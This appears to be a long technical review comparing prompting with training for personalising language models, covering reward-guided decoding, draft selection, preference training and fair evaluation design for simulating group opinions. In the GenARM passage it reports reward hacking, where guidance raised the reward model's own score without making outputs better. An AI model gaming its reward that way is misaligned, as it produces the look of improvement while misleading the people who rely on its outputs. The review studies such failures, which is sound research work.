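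The prompted judges also rated personalised responses too highly. Llama-3.3-70B's ratings had the highest correlation with human ratings but were the most inflated, so it was relatively good at ranking responses but bad at judging whether personalisation had helped at all. Several open models gave higher ratings to responses that openly mentioned a fact about the user, which barely affected the annotators' ratings.

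Training had a clearer advantage when the task was to decide which facts about a user should affect a response. Annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the prompted models marked 40% to 60%. The annotators considered only 37% of the best prompted model's selections relevant, compared with 61% for a 4B model trained on the annotators' decisions. Zhang and colleagues found that better prompts helped little. Some of the trained model's gain probably came from learning how rarely people consider such facts relevant, which is again knowledge about people in general and not about any one user.

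The three annotators in this study judged on behalf of strangers, and the reward models learned a single standard from all three. Neither the reward models nor the prompted judge had access to the real users' opinions. A personalised reward model trained on those opinions might do better, and so might a judge with the same user's past ratings in its prompt.

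## Does a trained reward model's advantage survive when the system has to write the response?

A reward model can predict people's choices well without helping a system write what they want. In the most direct test, putting a user's past choices in the prompt worked better than guiding the writing with any trained reward model, as long as the writing model had at least 3 billion parameters. Trained reward models have a clearer advantage when they choose among finished drafts. In one large experiment, training the writing model on preferences also beat prompting with ten examples in most cases.

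### Three ways to turn scores into text

The model that writes the responses is called the policy. A reward model can influence it in three ways:

1. In further training, the reward model's scores serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights. A common algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can go.
2. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N drafts and the system returns the one with the highest score. The weights stay the same, but every response costs N drafts.
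3. In reward-guided decoding, the reward model helps to choose each token (a word or part of a word) while the policy writes.

Training a separate policy for every user would be very expensive, so research on personalisation often uses the other two. A common form of guided decoding takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

log π(v | text so far) + λ r(text so far, v)

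Here π is the policy's probability for token v, r is the reward model's score for the text with v added, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

### Why a good judge of finished responses can be a bad guide

Reward models usually learn from complete responses, because people find it hard to compare unfinished ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained this way may give arbitrary scores to partial text.

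Suppose a user whose laptop has frozen likes some sympathy before the advice, and the reward model gives these scores:

| Text | Finished? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry to hear that. Try restarting it." | Yes | 2 |
| "Try restarting it." | Yes | 1 |
| "Sorry" | No | −1 |
| "Try" | No | 0.5 |

The reward model ranks the finished responses correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is perfect. Suppose the policy gives "Sorry" a 60% probability as the first word and "Try" 40%, and λ is 1. The guided scores are ln 0.6 − 1 = −1.51 for "Sorry" and ln 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.42 for "Try". The system therefore starts with "Try" and writes the response the user likes less, even though the policy alone favors "Sorry".

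*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring an unfinished text by its best possible completion. In the example, "Sorry" would score 2 and "Try" would score 1, and the guided scores would be 1.49 and 0.08. The method teaches a reward model this rule by alternating between ordinary training on complete pairs and training on the beginnings of preferred responses.

### From reward accuracy to policy accuracy

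Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested how much accuracy survives when personalised reward models guide a policy. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | What people chose between | Training users | New users | Average choices per new user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Summaries of Reddit posts | 10 | 31 | 100 |
| PRISM | Chatbot responses | 1,232 | 139 | 14.5 |
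| Pref-LaMP | Titles for research abstracts | 485 | 126 | 49.2 |

The reward models included VPL, PAL and PReF, as well as MPU, which uses a small separate network for each user, and LoRE, which scores a response with a few shared functions and learns how much weight each user gives them. Ordinary reward models with no information about the user served as baselines.

For each system, they measured policy accuracy, the fraction of held-out pairs for which the whole system scores the user's chosen response above the rejected one. With guided decoding, the system's score for a response is the sum of log π + λr over all its tokens. With examples in the prompt, it is the policy's average log probability per token. These are the results on TLDR with the largest policy, which had 1.7 billion parameters:

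| Reward model | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU, averaged version | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| None (policy alone) | – | 64.6% |

LoRE kept almost all of its accuracy, so guided decoding can work. But the other reward models in the table made the policy less accurate at identifying what users preferred. PAL had the highest reward accuracy, at 87.0%, but could not guide decoding.

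Rezk and colleagues compared the two rankings of methods using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of methods is in the same order in both rankings, 0 if half of the pairs are, and −1 if none are. Tau was 0.08 to 0.31 on TLDR and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. Even at 0.31, only about two-thirds of the pairs are in the same order. These figures are imprecise because they cover only eight methods. On PRISM, PReF had a higher reward accuracy than VPL (74.3% versus 68.4%) but a lower policy accuracy (57% to 59% versus 64% to 66%).

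An ordinary reward model again had the highest reward accuracy on PRISM, at 77.9% in a test that used only one pair per new user. On all of the new users' pairs, its accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 62.7% for the best personalised model.

### Measuring the writing itself

Policy accuracy still only concerns responses that already exist. Pref-LaMP makes it possible to test new text, because each researcher's real title is available for comparison. Rezk and colleagues mainly used ROUGE, a family of measures of word overlap. ROUGE-1 counts the words that the output shares with the reference. Precision is the shared words divided by the length of the output, recall is the shared words divided by the length of the reference, and the usual score combines them:

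ROUGE-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L works the same way but counts only the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, with gaps allowed.

ROUGE scores word overlap, which is a poor measure of values. If someone wrote "I support the new road", the output "I oppose the new road" shares four of five words and scores 0.8. "The bypass has my backing" expresses the same view as the original but shares only "the" and scores 0.2. ROUGE makes more sense for titles, where a writer's choices are mostly about wording, but a good score there shows that a system can imitate someone's writing, not that it can represent their moral or political views.

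The table shows ROUGE-1, multiplied by 100, for four sizes of the same policy. The prompts with examples contained eight of the researcher's past choices, picked either at random or for their similarity to the new abstract.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Best reward-guided method | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
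| Random examples in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Similar examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

Guided decoding worked best with the two smaller policies. With policies of 3 billion parameters or more, both kinds of prompt beat every reward-guided method, and at 7 billion the similar examples led by 2.9 points. The largest policy also kept improving with more than eight examples.

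Reward accuracy did not predict the quality of the titles. At 7 billion parameters, an ordinary reward model with 85.0% accuracy and LoRE with 65.6% both scored 46.0. Kendall's tau between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at every model size.

Some of this may come from the dataset. The rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper on a similar subject, so a reward model can score well by picking the title that fits the abstract, without using any information about the researcher. That would explain how the ordinary model reached 85%. The nearly identical scores also suggest that the reward models barely changed what the policy wrote.

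The comparison also favours prompting because the reward models for this dataset had only half a billion parameters, while the policies that read the examples had up to 7 billion. Larger policies could make better use of the prompt, but the reward models guiding them did not improve. A larger reward model might have done better.

The problem with unfinished text doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. GenARM, a reward model designed to score one token at a time, reached only 45.2 with the 7B policy, slightly below the policy with no information about the user. Yet GenARM scored its own guided titles above the unguided ones 99.8% of the time. By ROUGE, the guided titles were no closer to the researchers' titles, so the guidance had only raised the reward model's score, a failure known as reward hacking.

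Ma and colleagues are more optimistic about reward accuracy, and call accuracy on their benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench*, a "faithful predictor" of a reward model's effect. They ranked six ordinary reward models by accuracy on the benchmark, then by how much each one improved the responses of a 0.5B policy. A 32B model checked the responses against each user's rubric. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. When the reward models were ranked by accuracy on pairs from PRISM instead, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.14. With only six models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

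### Choosing among finished drafts

Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem with unfinished text, and here training did much better. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, had a 4B policy write 30 drafts for each request, with examples of the user's past writing in its prompt. The tasks covered headlines, paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and online posts. A selector then chose one draft, and the score was the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L against what the user had really written. On headlines, the selectors compared as follows:

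| Selector | Score | Change from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.155 | – |
| 4B model prompted with a persona, comparing pairs | 0.157 | +1.3% |
| GPT model prompted with the user's history, rating each draft | 0.144 | −7.1% |
| Reward model trained for each user | 0.179 | +15.5% |

The 4B judge ran a knockout tournament between the drafts. It agreed with ROUGE on 49.9% of pairs, no better than a coin toss.

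The exact gains are uncertain because the paper gives different scores for random choice on this task, ranging from about 0.13 to 0.19. The trained model is ahead whichever score is used as the baseline, and the paper reports its gain over the lowest one as 39.3%. Against that lowest baseline, the GPT model's score would be an improvement rather than a loss.

Zhang and He also derive how much a selector can gain. If a selector's scores have correlation ρ with the true quality of the drafts, the expected quality of its choice is roughly

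μ + ρσc√(ln N)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drafts' quality and c is a constant. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 30 drafts is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. A selector with a correlation of 0.5 gains about one standard deviation, one with a correlation of zero gains nothing, and one with a negative correlation makes the result worse with every extra draft.

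Training a reward model did not guarantee a useful correlation. For paper titles, a reward model trained on all users together ranked the drafts in the wrong direction for 46% of requests. Reward models trained separately for each user sometimes gave nearly the same score to every draft, as they did for a quarter of the users on product reviews.

The successful version predicts both a score, μ, and its own uncertainty, σ², for each draft. If y is the draft's real ROUGE score, the main part of its training loss is

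½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

When a score is hard to predict, the model can raise σ² so that the example influences μ less. The system then selects drafts by μ alone. Averaged over the five tasks, the effective correlation with ROUGE was 0.61, compared with 0.20 for the shared reward model and 0.19 for separate models without the uncertainty term. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new loss rather than from giving each user a separate model. Zhang and He did not test a shared model with the new loss, so their results can't show how much of the remaining advantage comes from personalization.

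The trained selector had two other advantages. First, it learned from ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap, and the test used the same scores, while the prompted judges had no training in predicting them. Its gain on headlines was 6.0% by a measure that compares meanings instead of words. Second, the test used the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories in each dataset, and the gains shrank considerably with less data per user.

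### What the trained selector learns

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, studied the same kind of selection on nine datasets. A 7B policy wrote 64 drafts with information about the user in its prompt. They measured the largest possible gain from selection by picking the draft with the highest ROUGE-L score against the reference text. They then had four general reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which also saw the user's profile, choose a draft. The best model never captured more than 23% of the possible gain, and on two of the three sets of long answers its choice was worse than a single draft.

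The alternative is a ranking network with about 3 million parameters. It takes the policy's internal activations for the request, the user's profile and each draft as input, and predicts the draft's ROUGE-L score. It beat all four general reward models on every dataset. Fine-tuning one of the 8B reward models on the same kind of data worked better, but a 30-million-parameter version of the ranking network achieved 45% to 94% of that model's gain.

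On three datasets of personalised recommendations, Ma, Zhang and Zhao also tried personalised reward models and a judge prompted with a SynthesizeMe persona. Higher ROUGE-L is better:

| Selector | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B judge, no persona | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.138 |
| 8B judge with a persona | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| Small ranking network | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
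| Group Preference Optimization | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |

The prompted judge with a persona captured only 1% to 2% of the possible gain. But the trained selectors' scores changed by at most 0.0008 when the researchers gave them another user's information, so they were not relying on knowledge of the individual user either. The policy had already used the profile to write the drafts, so the selectors mainly had to recognise which drafts resembled the reference texts in general. Ordinary reward models seemed to have a similar advantage over prompted judges on chatbot choices.

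These results also measure word overlap, but the ranking network beat the general reward models on all nine datasets by BLEU, another overlap measure, which it had not been trained on. The same draft scored highest on both measures for only 12% to 37% of requests, so it is uncertain which draft is best. Gemini, not the users, apparently wrote the references for the three sets of long answers, fitting them to each user's rubric.

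The ranking network can also guide decoding. It leaves the policy's choice unchanged when the next token is fairly certain, and otherwise shifts it in the direction that would raise the predicted score. For short texts and long answers, one guided response was on average about as good as the network's choice from two to four drafts. Most of the possible gain still required writing many drafts and choosing among them. Writing the drafts takes most of the time, about 1.5 seconds each on Zhang and He's hardware, compared with about 2 milliseconds to score one.

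### Prompting the writer or prompting the selector

Rezk and colleagues found that examples in a prompt beat trained reward models, while Zhang and He found the opposite. Both can be right because the prompted models had different jobs. In the first study, the model that read the examples also wrote the title, so it could copy a researcher's habits, such as putting a colon in every title, without having to explain or score them. In the second, the prompted model was a judge that had to tell apart 30 drafts. The model that wrote those drafts had already seen the user's examples, so the most obvious differences between that user's style and everyone else's had mostly gone.

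Zhang and He also varied the writer's prompt, and the results suggest that it can matter more than the selector. One version contained a description of the user's style, and another contained the same description plus retrieved examples:

| Task | Description, random draft | Description, best of 30 | Description and examples, random draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.112 | 0.218 | 0.376 |
| Paper titles | 0.381 | 0.477 | 0.584 |
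| Abstracts | 0.243 | 0.271 | 0.406 |
| Online posts | 0.189 | 0.226 | 0.245 |
| Product reviews | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.259 |

In all five tasks, a random draft from the richer prompt scored higher than the draft a perfect selector chose from 30 written with the poorer prompt. The jump on headlines warrants some caution because it is surprisingly large. A random headline draft written with examples but no description scored only 0.13 to 0.19. The trained selector still helped with the richer prompt, raising the headline score from 0.376 to 0.531.

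The evidence against prompted selectors comes mostly from small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Ryan and colleagues found that a 70B judge made better use of a user's past choices than judges of those sizes did. The GPT model that rated headlines is an exception, but it scored drafts one at a time on a scale from 1 to 10, which makes it hard to separate 30 similar headlines.

### Training the writer on varied choices

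Developers can also skip the selector and train the policy on people's choices. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led by researchers at Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) used the same preference data in a prompt and in three kinds of training. They found that the method mattered less than whether the responses in the data differed enough from one another.

They started with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses whose values differed along two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But in English, 21 language models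 almost always gave secular and self-expressive responses, and the range of those responses covered only 41% of the American participants' preferences.

Preference data is limited because people can only choose from the responses they see. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss and all four responses are secular, we can't tell from a religious person's choice whether they wanted a religious response.

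To test the effect, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets from PRISM's opening messages, each with four responses per message. One used independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, and another used PRISM's original responses from 21 models. For the third, they asked Llama to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single output, which lets the model make each response different from the others. On separate everyday requests, this method raised the share of response sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%, and with at least one survival response from 30% to 53%.

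A GPT-4o judge then chose the response in each set that best expressed a target value, and four methods tried to learn that value from the choices:

- Prompting showed the model ten random messages with their chosen responses.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the chosen responses.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) trained it to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model.
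- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) had it write four responses at a time, scored them with the judge, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

DPO and GRPO both started from the fine-tuned model. The next table gives the win rate against the original model, averaged over the four target values, so 50% means no improvement.

| Method | 8B, one model | 8B, 21 models | 8B, varied | 70B, one model | 70B, 21 models | 70B, varied |
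|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 50% | 51% | 57% | 50% | 53% | 63% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| DPO | 55% | 58% | 82% | 54% | 57% | 79% |
| GRPO | 52% | 57% | 79% | 53% | 55% | 72% |

When the responses were similar, neither prompting nor training achieved much. Using 21 models instead of one barely helped, but adding a sentence that asked one model for varied responses helped in 31 of the 32 combinations of method, model size and value. The exception was prompting the 8B model toward survival values, where the original PRISM responses worked better.

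With varied data, DPO gave the best average results. Taking 50% as the starting point, prompting recovered 20% of DPO's gain with the 8B model and 46% with the 70B model. The average hides large differences between the values, shown here for the 70B model:

| Target value | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-expression | 86% | 70% | 87% | 64% |
| Secular-rational | 56% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
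| Traditional | 59% | 71% | 82% | 79% |
| Survival | 53% | 78% | 85% | 88% |

For self-expression, prompting did as well as DPO and far better than the other two kinds of training. For traditional and survival values, which the models rarely express by default, it did far worse than all three. Ten examples may be enough to strengthen a tendency a model already has but not to reverse one.

Training used more information than prompting. Each prompt contained ten chosen responses and no rejected ones, while training drew on about 4,900 messages. The prompt also never named the target value. A sentence saying that the user holds traditional values might have worked much better than ten examples from which the model had to infer this.

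The choice of judge probably favoured training as well. The same GPT-4o judge labelled the data, provided the reward for GRPO and evaluated the results. On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, its accuracy was 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. A model trained on thousands of its labels can learn its mistakes, which then count as successes in the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used one judge to isolate the effect of the candidate responses. That is reasonable for comparing the three datasets, but it makes the comparison between prompting and training less reliable.

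Training also needed more monitoring and computing time than prompting. Some GRPO models learned to answer "no" to almost everything until the researchers strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. One DPO model began producing counting sequences such as "1, 2, 3". Each training run took one to ten hours on at least eight GPUs, while generating all the prompted responses for one model took ten minutes or less.

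## What would a fair comparison give to each side?

A fair comparison gives prompting and training the same information about the group and the same tuning effort, then tests both on new questions. Whether both should also use the same model depends on what the researcher wants to know. None of the main comparisons meets all these conditions. The most common imbalance is that one side gets more information, and that side is usually training.

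### Information and test questions

The trained models in the SubPOP experiments learned from 3,229 poll questions, while the longest prompt contained five. When training gives better results under those conditions, the cause may be the updated weights or the extra data. Thousands of poll results may not fit in a prompt, so being able to learn from them is a real advantage of training. A study can measure how much that advantage matters by also training a model on only the data in the prompt.

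How much the extra data helps depends on the test questions. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) separates two tasks. In "enhancement", a model trains on some people's answers to a question and predicts how other people answer the same question. In "generation", it predicts answers to new questions or answers from new kinds of respondents. Enhancement strongly favours training unless the prompt includes those answers too. An enhancement test also needs a plain count of the training answers as a baseline, because a count of 200 people's answers estimates a 50% share with a standard error of only 3.5 percentage points.

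Simple statistical models are a useful check on both prompting and training. Besides their lookup table, Chen and colleagues fitted logistic regression and random forests to people's demographics and answers. On American attitudes, no prompted language model did as well as these models. If a trained language model beats a prompted one but loses to a regression on the same data, neither language model is a good choice for that task.

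### Same model or same budget?

Papers often mix two reasonable questions. One is whether changing the weights adds anything, and testing this requires the same model and data on both sides. The other is whether a fixed budget is better spent on prompting a stronger model or training a smaller one. For the second question the models should differ, but the study has to count all the costs.

The evidence on budgets is mixed. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the trained Llama-2-7B came closer to groups' answers on OpinionQA (a distance of 0.106) than the best prompt for Llama-3-70B (0.138), a newer model with ten times as many parameters. But in Zhang and colleagues' study of steering, which measured accuracy instead of distance, a prompted GPT-4.1 nearly matched the fine-tuned small models. Neither result settles whether training the weights works better than prompting, because the comparisons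 changed the model as well as the method.

Even "the same model" is ambiguous, because most models come in a base version and a chat version, which suit different answer formats. Requiring both sides to use the same version can handicap either side. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) deals with this by testing matched pairs of base and chat models. A comparison with training could let each side pick its better version, as long as it reports results for both versions.

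### Effort on the prompt

A comparison that tries many training settings but only one prompt favours training, because the prompt's wording alone can change the conclusion. In the SubPOP experiments with Llama-3-70B on OpinionQA, the best of the three group wordings recovers 48% of the gain that training achieves over a uniform guess. The worst wording does worse than a uniform guess, by 37% of that gain. The best and worst wordings differ by 0.071, which is more than the 0.044 between the best wording and training.

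*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) identifies nine common kinds of persona prompt in a sample of 47 papers. Each combines one of three ways of assigning the role ("You are...", "Think of..." or an interview) with one of three ways of signalling the group (a plain description, a survey-style list of traits or a name such as "Ms. Garcia"). OLMo-2-7B matched real groups' opinions best. Its distance from them was about 0.12 when an interview stated the demographics openly and 0.14 when the prompt assigned the role directly, compared with 0.25 for random answers. In the SubPOP experiments, question-and-answer prompts, which resemble an interview, were also the best label prompts for all four models on both test sets.

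Wording affected written answers much more. When OLMo-2-32B was prompted in English to "think of" a Hispanic person, about 99% of the self-descriptions it wrote were not in English. With the interview format, all of them were in English.

Tuning prompts automatically can help. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) divided the average distance between models' and countries' answers by the average distance between the countries' own answers. The ratio was 6.14 with an instruction prompt from earlier work and 1.94 after a program searched for better instructions and examples. Even then, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from a country's answers as another country's were. The program also used real answers to half of the questions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of tuning from that of extra information.

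### How the model gives its answer

Khan and colleagues also tested five leading models of the time on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of real differences between countries on the same 0-to-1 scale. In another test, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others when it had to choose, but it chose the neutral option every time the scale included one.

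Randomising the option order removes one source of error for both prompting and training. The answer format is harder to equalise, because reading letter probabilities favours training. In tests by Lutz and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option more than 99.9% of the probability in 88% of cases. It scored worse than random answers, although it usually identified the majority view. Training such a model on poll percentages would greatly improve its score even if it learned nothing new about any group.

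Having a model state percentages avoids much of this problem, but the comparison then applies only to that format. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus had the lowest distance of all the models when it stated percentages, but did worse than GPT-3.5 when the models wrote sample answers. A researcher who plans to simulate individual respondents should therefore test individual answers.

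Small differences in procedure can matter too. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) samples its prompted and fine-tuned models at the same temperature, which controls how much answers vary. But some of its prompts let the model reason before answering, while its fine-tuning examples contain only the final answer.

### How the main comparisons measure up

| Comparison | Same model? | Information: prompt / training | Effort on the prompt | Same answer format? | Test | Scored against |
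|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Yes | Label and up to 5 questions / 3,229 questions | Three label wordings, one layout for examples | For labels, but not for examples | New questions and some new groups | Real percentages |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | 15 or 20 answers / the same, plus other groups' answers | Group not named | No, one option against percentages | New groups, apparently old questions | Real percentages |
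| Shetty and colleagues | Same main model | One instruction / six collections of political texts | One sentence | Yes, but different lengths | Health questions | Listed values, poll answers, people and GPT-4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, steering | Yes for small models, no for GPT-4.1 | Value or group name / the same, plus labelled examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Yes | Same datasets as in training | Dataset labels |
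| Ryan and colleagues | Same sizes | A few choices by one user / many users' choices | Automatic search | Yes | Same platforms | Users' choices |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues, varied responses | Yes | 10 chosen responses / about 4,900 messages | Random examples, value not named | Yes | Same four target values | The AI judge that labelled the data |
| Zhang and He, choosing drafts | No, 4B judge against 1.5B reward models | User's history or persona / scored drafts | Persona and tournament | No, picks against scores | Same users, new requests | Word overlap, also the training target |

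In nearly every row, the trained models had more information about people's answers or preferences than the prompted models did. Shetty and colleagues are the exception because their specialised models were trained only on political texts, so their result is weak evidence against training on relevant answers.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. When Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism on OpinionQA, it reduced errors about groups' most common answers from 72.7% to 55.6%. But its estimates of the proportion of a group choosing each answer were much less accurate than a uniform guess, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.285 compared with 0.178.

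### A full design for one group

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training helps a model represent rural teachers. A fair test of the effect of changing the weights could work like this:

1. Poll 600 rural teachers on 140 new questions, after the cut-off date of the model's training data. Keep 100 questions for the final test and set aside the other 40 as possible examples.
2. Collect older polls of many other groups. Use them both to train the model and to choose the prompt's wording, layout and answer format, with the same number of trial versions for each side.
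3. For each run, draw 20 of the 40 example questions. Every method that receives information about teachers gets the group's name and the same 20 sets of percentages.
4. Run the original model with and without that information. Train one copy of the model on the older polls with all group names and examples removed, and another copy with them included.
5. Repeat the test with other draws of 20 questions and with the options in different orders.

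Before seeing any results, the researcher should publish the main measure and the rule for choosing a prompt. Khan and colleagues recommend this practice, called pre-registration, because small changes in method make it easy to find a set-up that supports almost any conclusion.

The results might look like this, as average Wasserstein distances on the 100 test questions:

| | No information about teachers | Name and 20 answers |
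|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Trained model | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The tuned prompt recovers (0.20 − 0.14) / (0.20 − 0.10) = 60% of the gain from training. But the trained model achieves 80% of that gain without information about teachers. Most of the benefit of training therefore comes from learning how people in general answer polls. Without the lower-left figure, researchers could easily credit all of the benefit to a better understanding of the group.

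The prompt's gain may also be general, since 20 real answers can correct a model's overall bias whoever gave them. To check, the researcher gives each method the name and answers of another group, such as urban engineers, and still scores the predictions against the teachers:

swap penalty = distance with the other group's information − distance with the teachers' information

If the prompted model's distance rises from 0.14 to 0.15, its penalty is only 0.01, so it makes little use of what is specific to teachers. If the trained model's distance rises from 0.10 to 0.13, its penalty is 0.03, so it uses that information more. Swapping the name and the answers separately would show which the model relies on. The penalty should also be larger for groups whose real opinions are further from the teachers'. But a large penalty doesn't prove accuracy, because a model that caricatures both groups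 would also have one.

Chance limits how small a difference between the methods the test can detect. With 600 respondents, a 50% share has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Resampling the teachers, as in the SubPOP experiments, shows how far apart two samples of real people would be. If the difference between two methods' errors varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.08, its average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.008. A difference of 0.04 would then be clear, but the prompted model's swap penalty of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

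The researcher should also check the variety of the answers, because 20 sets of answers are little data if a method trains on them directly. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that a model trained on limited data can have too much variety or too little. Their measure starts from the probability that two random answers agree:

C(p) = Σ p(i)²

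If teachers split 60/40 on a question, two picked at random agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Two answers sampled from a model that predicts 90/10 agree 82% of the time, so the ratio of the model's agreement to the teachers' is 0.82 / 0.52 = 1.6. Three of the four small chatbots tested started with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on three surveys. With enough training data, all four came close to the ideal ratio of 1.

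Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two probabilities of agreement is at most the square root of the KL divergence, which is the loss SubPOP training minimises. For the 90/10 prediction, the loss is 0.31, so the limit is 0.56, and the actual gap is 0.30. As the loss approaches zero, the variety in the model's answers must approach the variety in the group's.

### Poll results the model has already seen

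A model's pretraining data, used in the first and largest stage of its training, may include a poll's results, because polling organisations and newspapers publish them online. The model could then repeat a memorised percentage without being able to predict opinion on a new question. Excluding the poll from the fine-tuning data doesn't prevent this.

When both sides use the same model, they start with the same memorised data, so contamination affects the comparison less than it affects the scores. It can still favour one side if prompting brings out memorised figures better than training does, or the reverse. The risk is greater when a study compares a new prompted model with an older trained one, because the new model's pretraining data is usually more recent and may include more of the test's answers.

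Lutz and colleagues consider contamination unlikely in their tests because none of the models matched OpinionQA especially well. That argument is weak for models scored on the probabilities they assign to answer letters, because a chatbot could have memorized that 60% of a group chose an option and still put 99.9% of its probability on that option.

Recent polls are a better safeguard. Chen and colleagues used American survey data from 2016 to 2024, but they say this only partly reduces the problem. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes a survey on the 2025 German election, conducted after the Llama 3 models and OLMo's training data were released, so those models could not have seen the results.

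Even a new poll may repeat old questions, and public opinion often changes slowly. A model could therefore score well on a 2026 poll by reproducing 2022 results from its training data. Such predictions may be useful, but anyone could get them by looking up the earlier poll, so its results should serve as a baseline.

Comparing results on old and new polls can show how much memory matters. Suppose a prompted model's distance is 0.10 on old polls and 0.15 on new ones, while a trained model scores 0.09 and 0.10. Prompting nearly matches training on the old polls but falls behind on the new ones. The prompted model may remember the old polls, or the new questions may suit the trained model better. To check, the researcher can repeat the test with models whose training data ended before either set of polls. If prompting still falls behind on the new questions, memory is probably not the reason.

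### A judge that shares the model's biases

Survey questions with fixed options don't need a judge, but written responses usually do, including those in some survey research. *Emulate or Estimate?* has models answer in their own words, then uses a language model as a judge to assign each response to an option. The judge's agreement with an expert was 0.66 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If chance agreement were 40%, the judge and the expert would have agreed about 80% of the time.

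Overall agreement can hide a serious bias. Suppose people prefer system A in half of all cases and system B in the other half:

| | Unbiased judge | Judge that favours A |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when people prefer A | 80% | 90% |
| Agrees when people prefer B | 80% | 70% |
| Overall agreement with people | 80% | 80% |
| Measured win rate for A | 50% | 60% |

Both judges agree with people equally often, but one scores a tie as a clear win. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) checks for this by comparing its judge with human raters separately for GPT and Claude outputs. The raters knew neither the model nor the judge's score. A comparison of prompting and training could check its judge against human raters separately for each method.

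Several known biases could produce such a false win. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour their own writing, and later work that links this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found that strong judges were still highly susceptible to several. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a tendency to favour dominant or Western values, though the list doesn't measure its strength. A judge with this bias could mark down an accurate account of a minority's views and reward a version closer to its own views.

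A judge's bias can help either training or prompting. It favours training when the same judge labels the training data and scores the results, as in the study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. A judge from the same family as the prompted model may favour the prompt. In the health benchmark by Shetty and colleagues, GPT-4 compared responses from two systems that both used ChatGPT as the main model, so some of this family preference should cancel out. But Modular Pluralism's responses also drew on comments from another company's models, which may have made them less familiar to GPT-4. That could be one reason GPT-4 rated the system less favourably than people did.

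*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, used better controls. Its main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and the study tested no other models from Anthropic. GLM-4.7, a judge from another company, scored all the responses again and produced a consistent ranking of the models. The study also compared the main judge with human annotators. Hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly.

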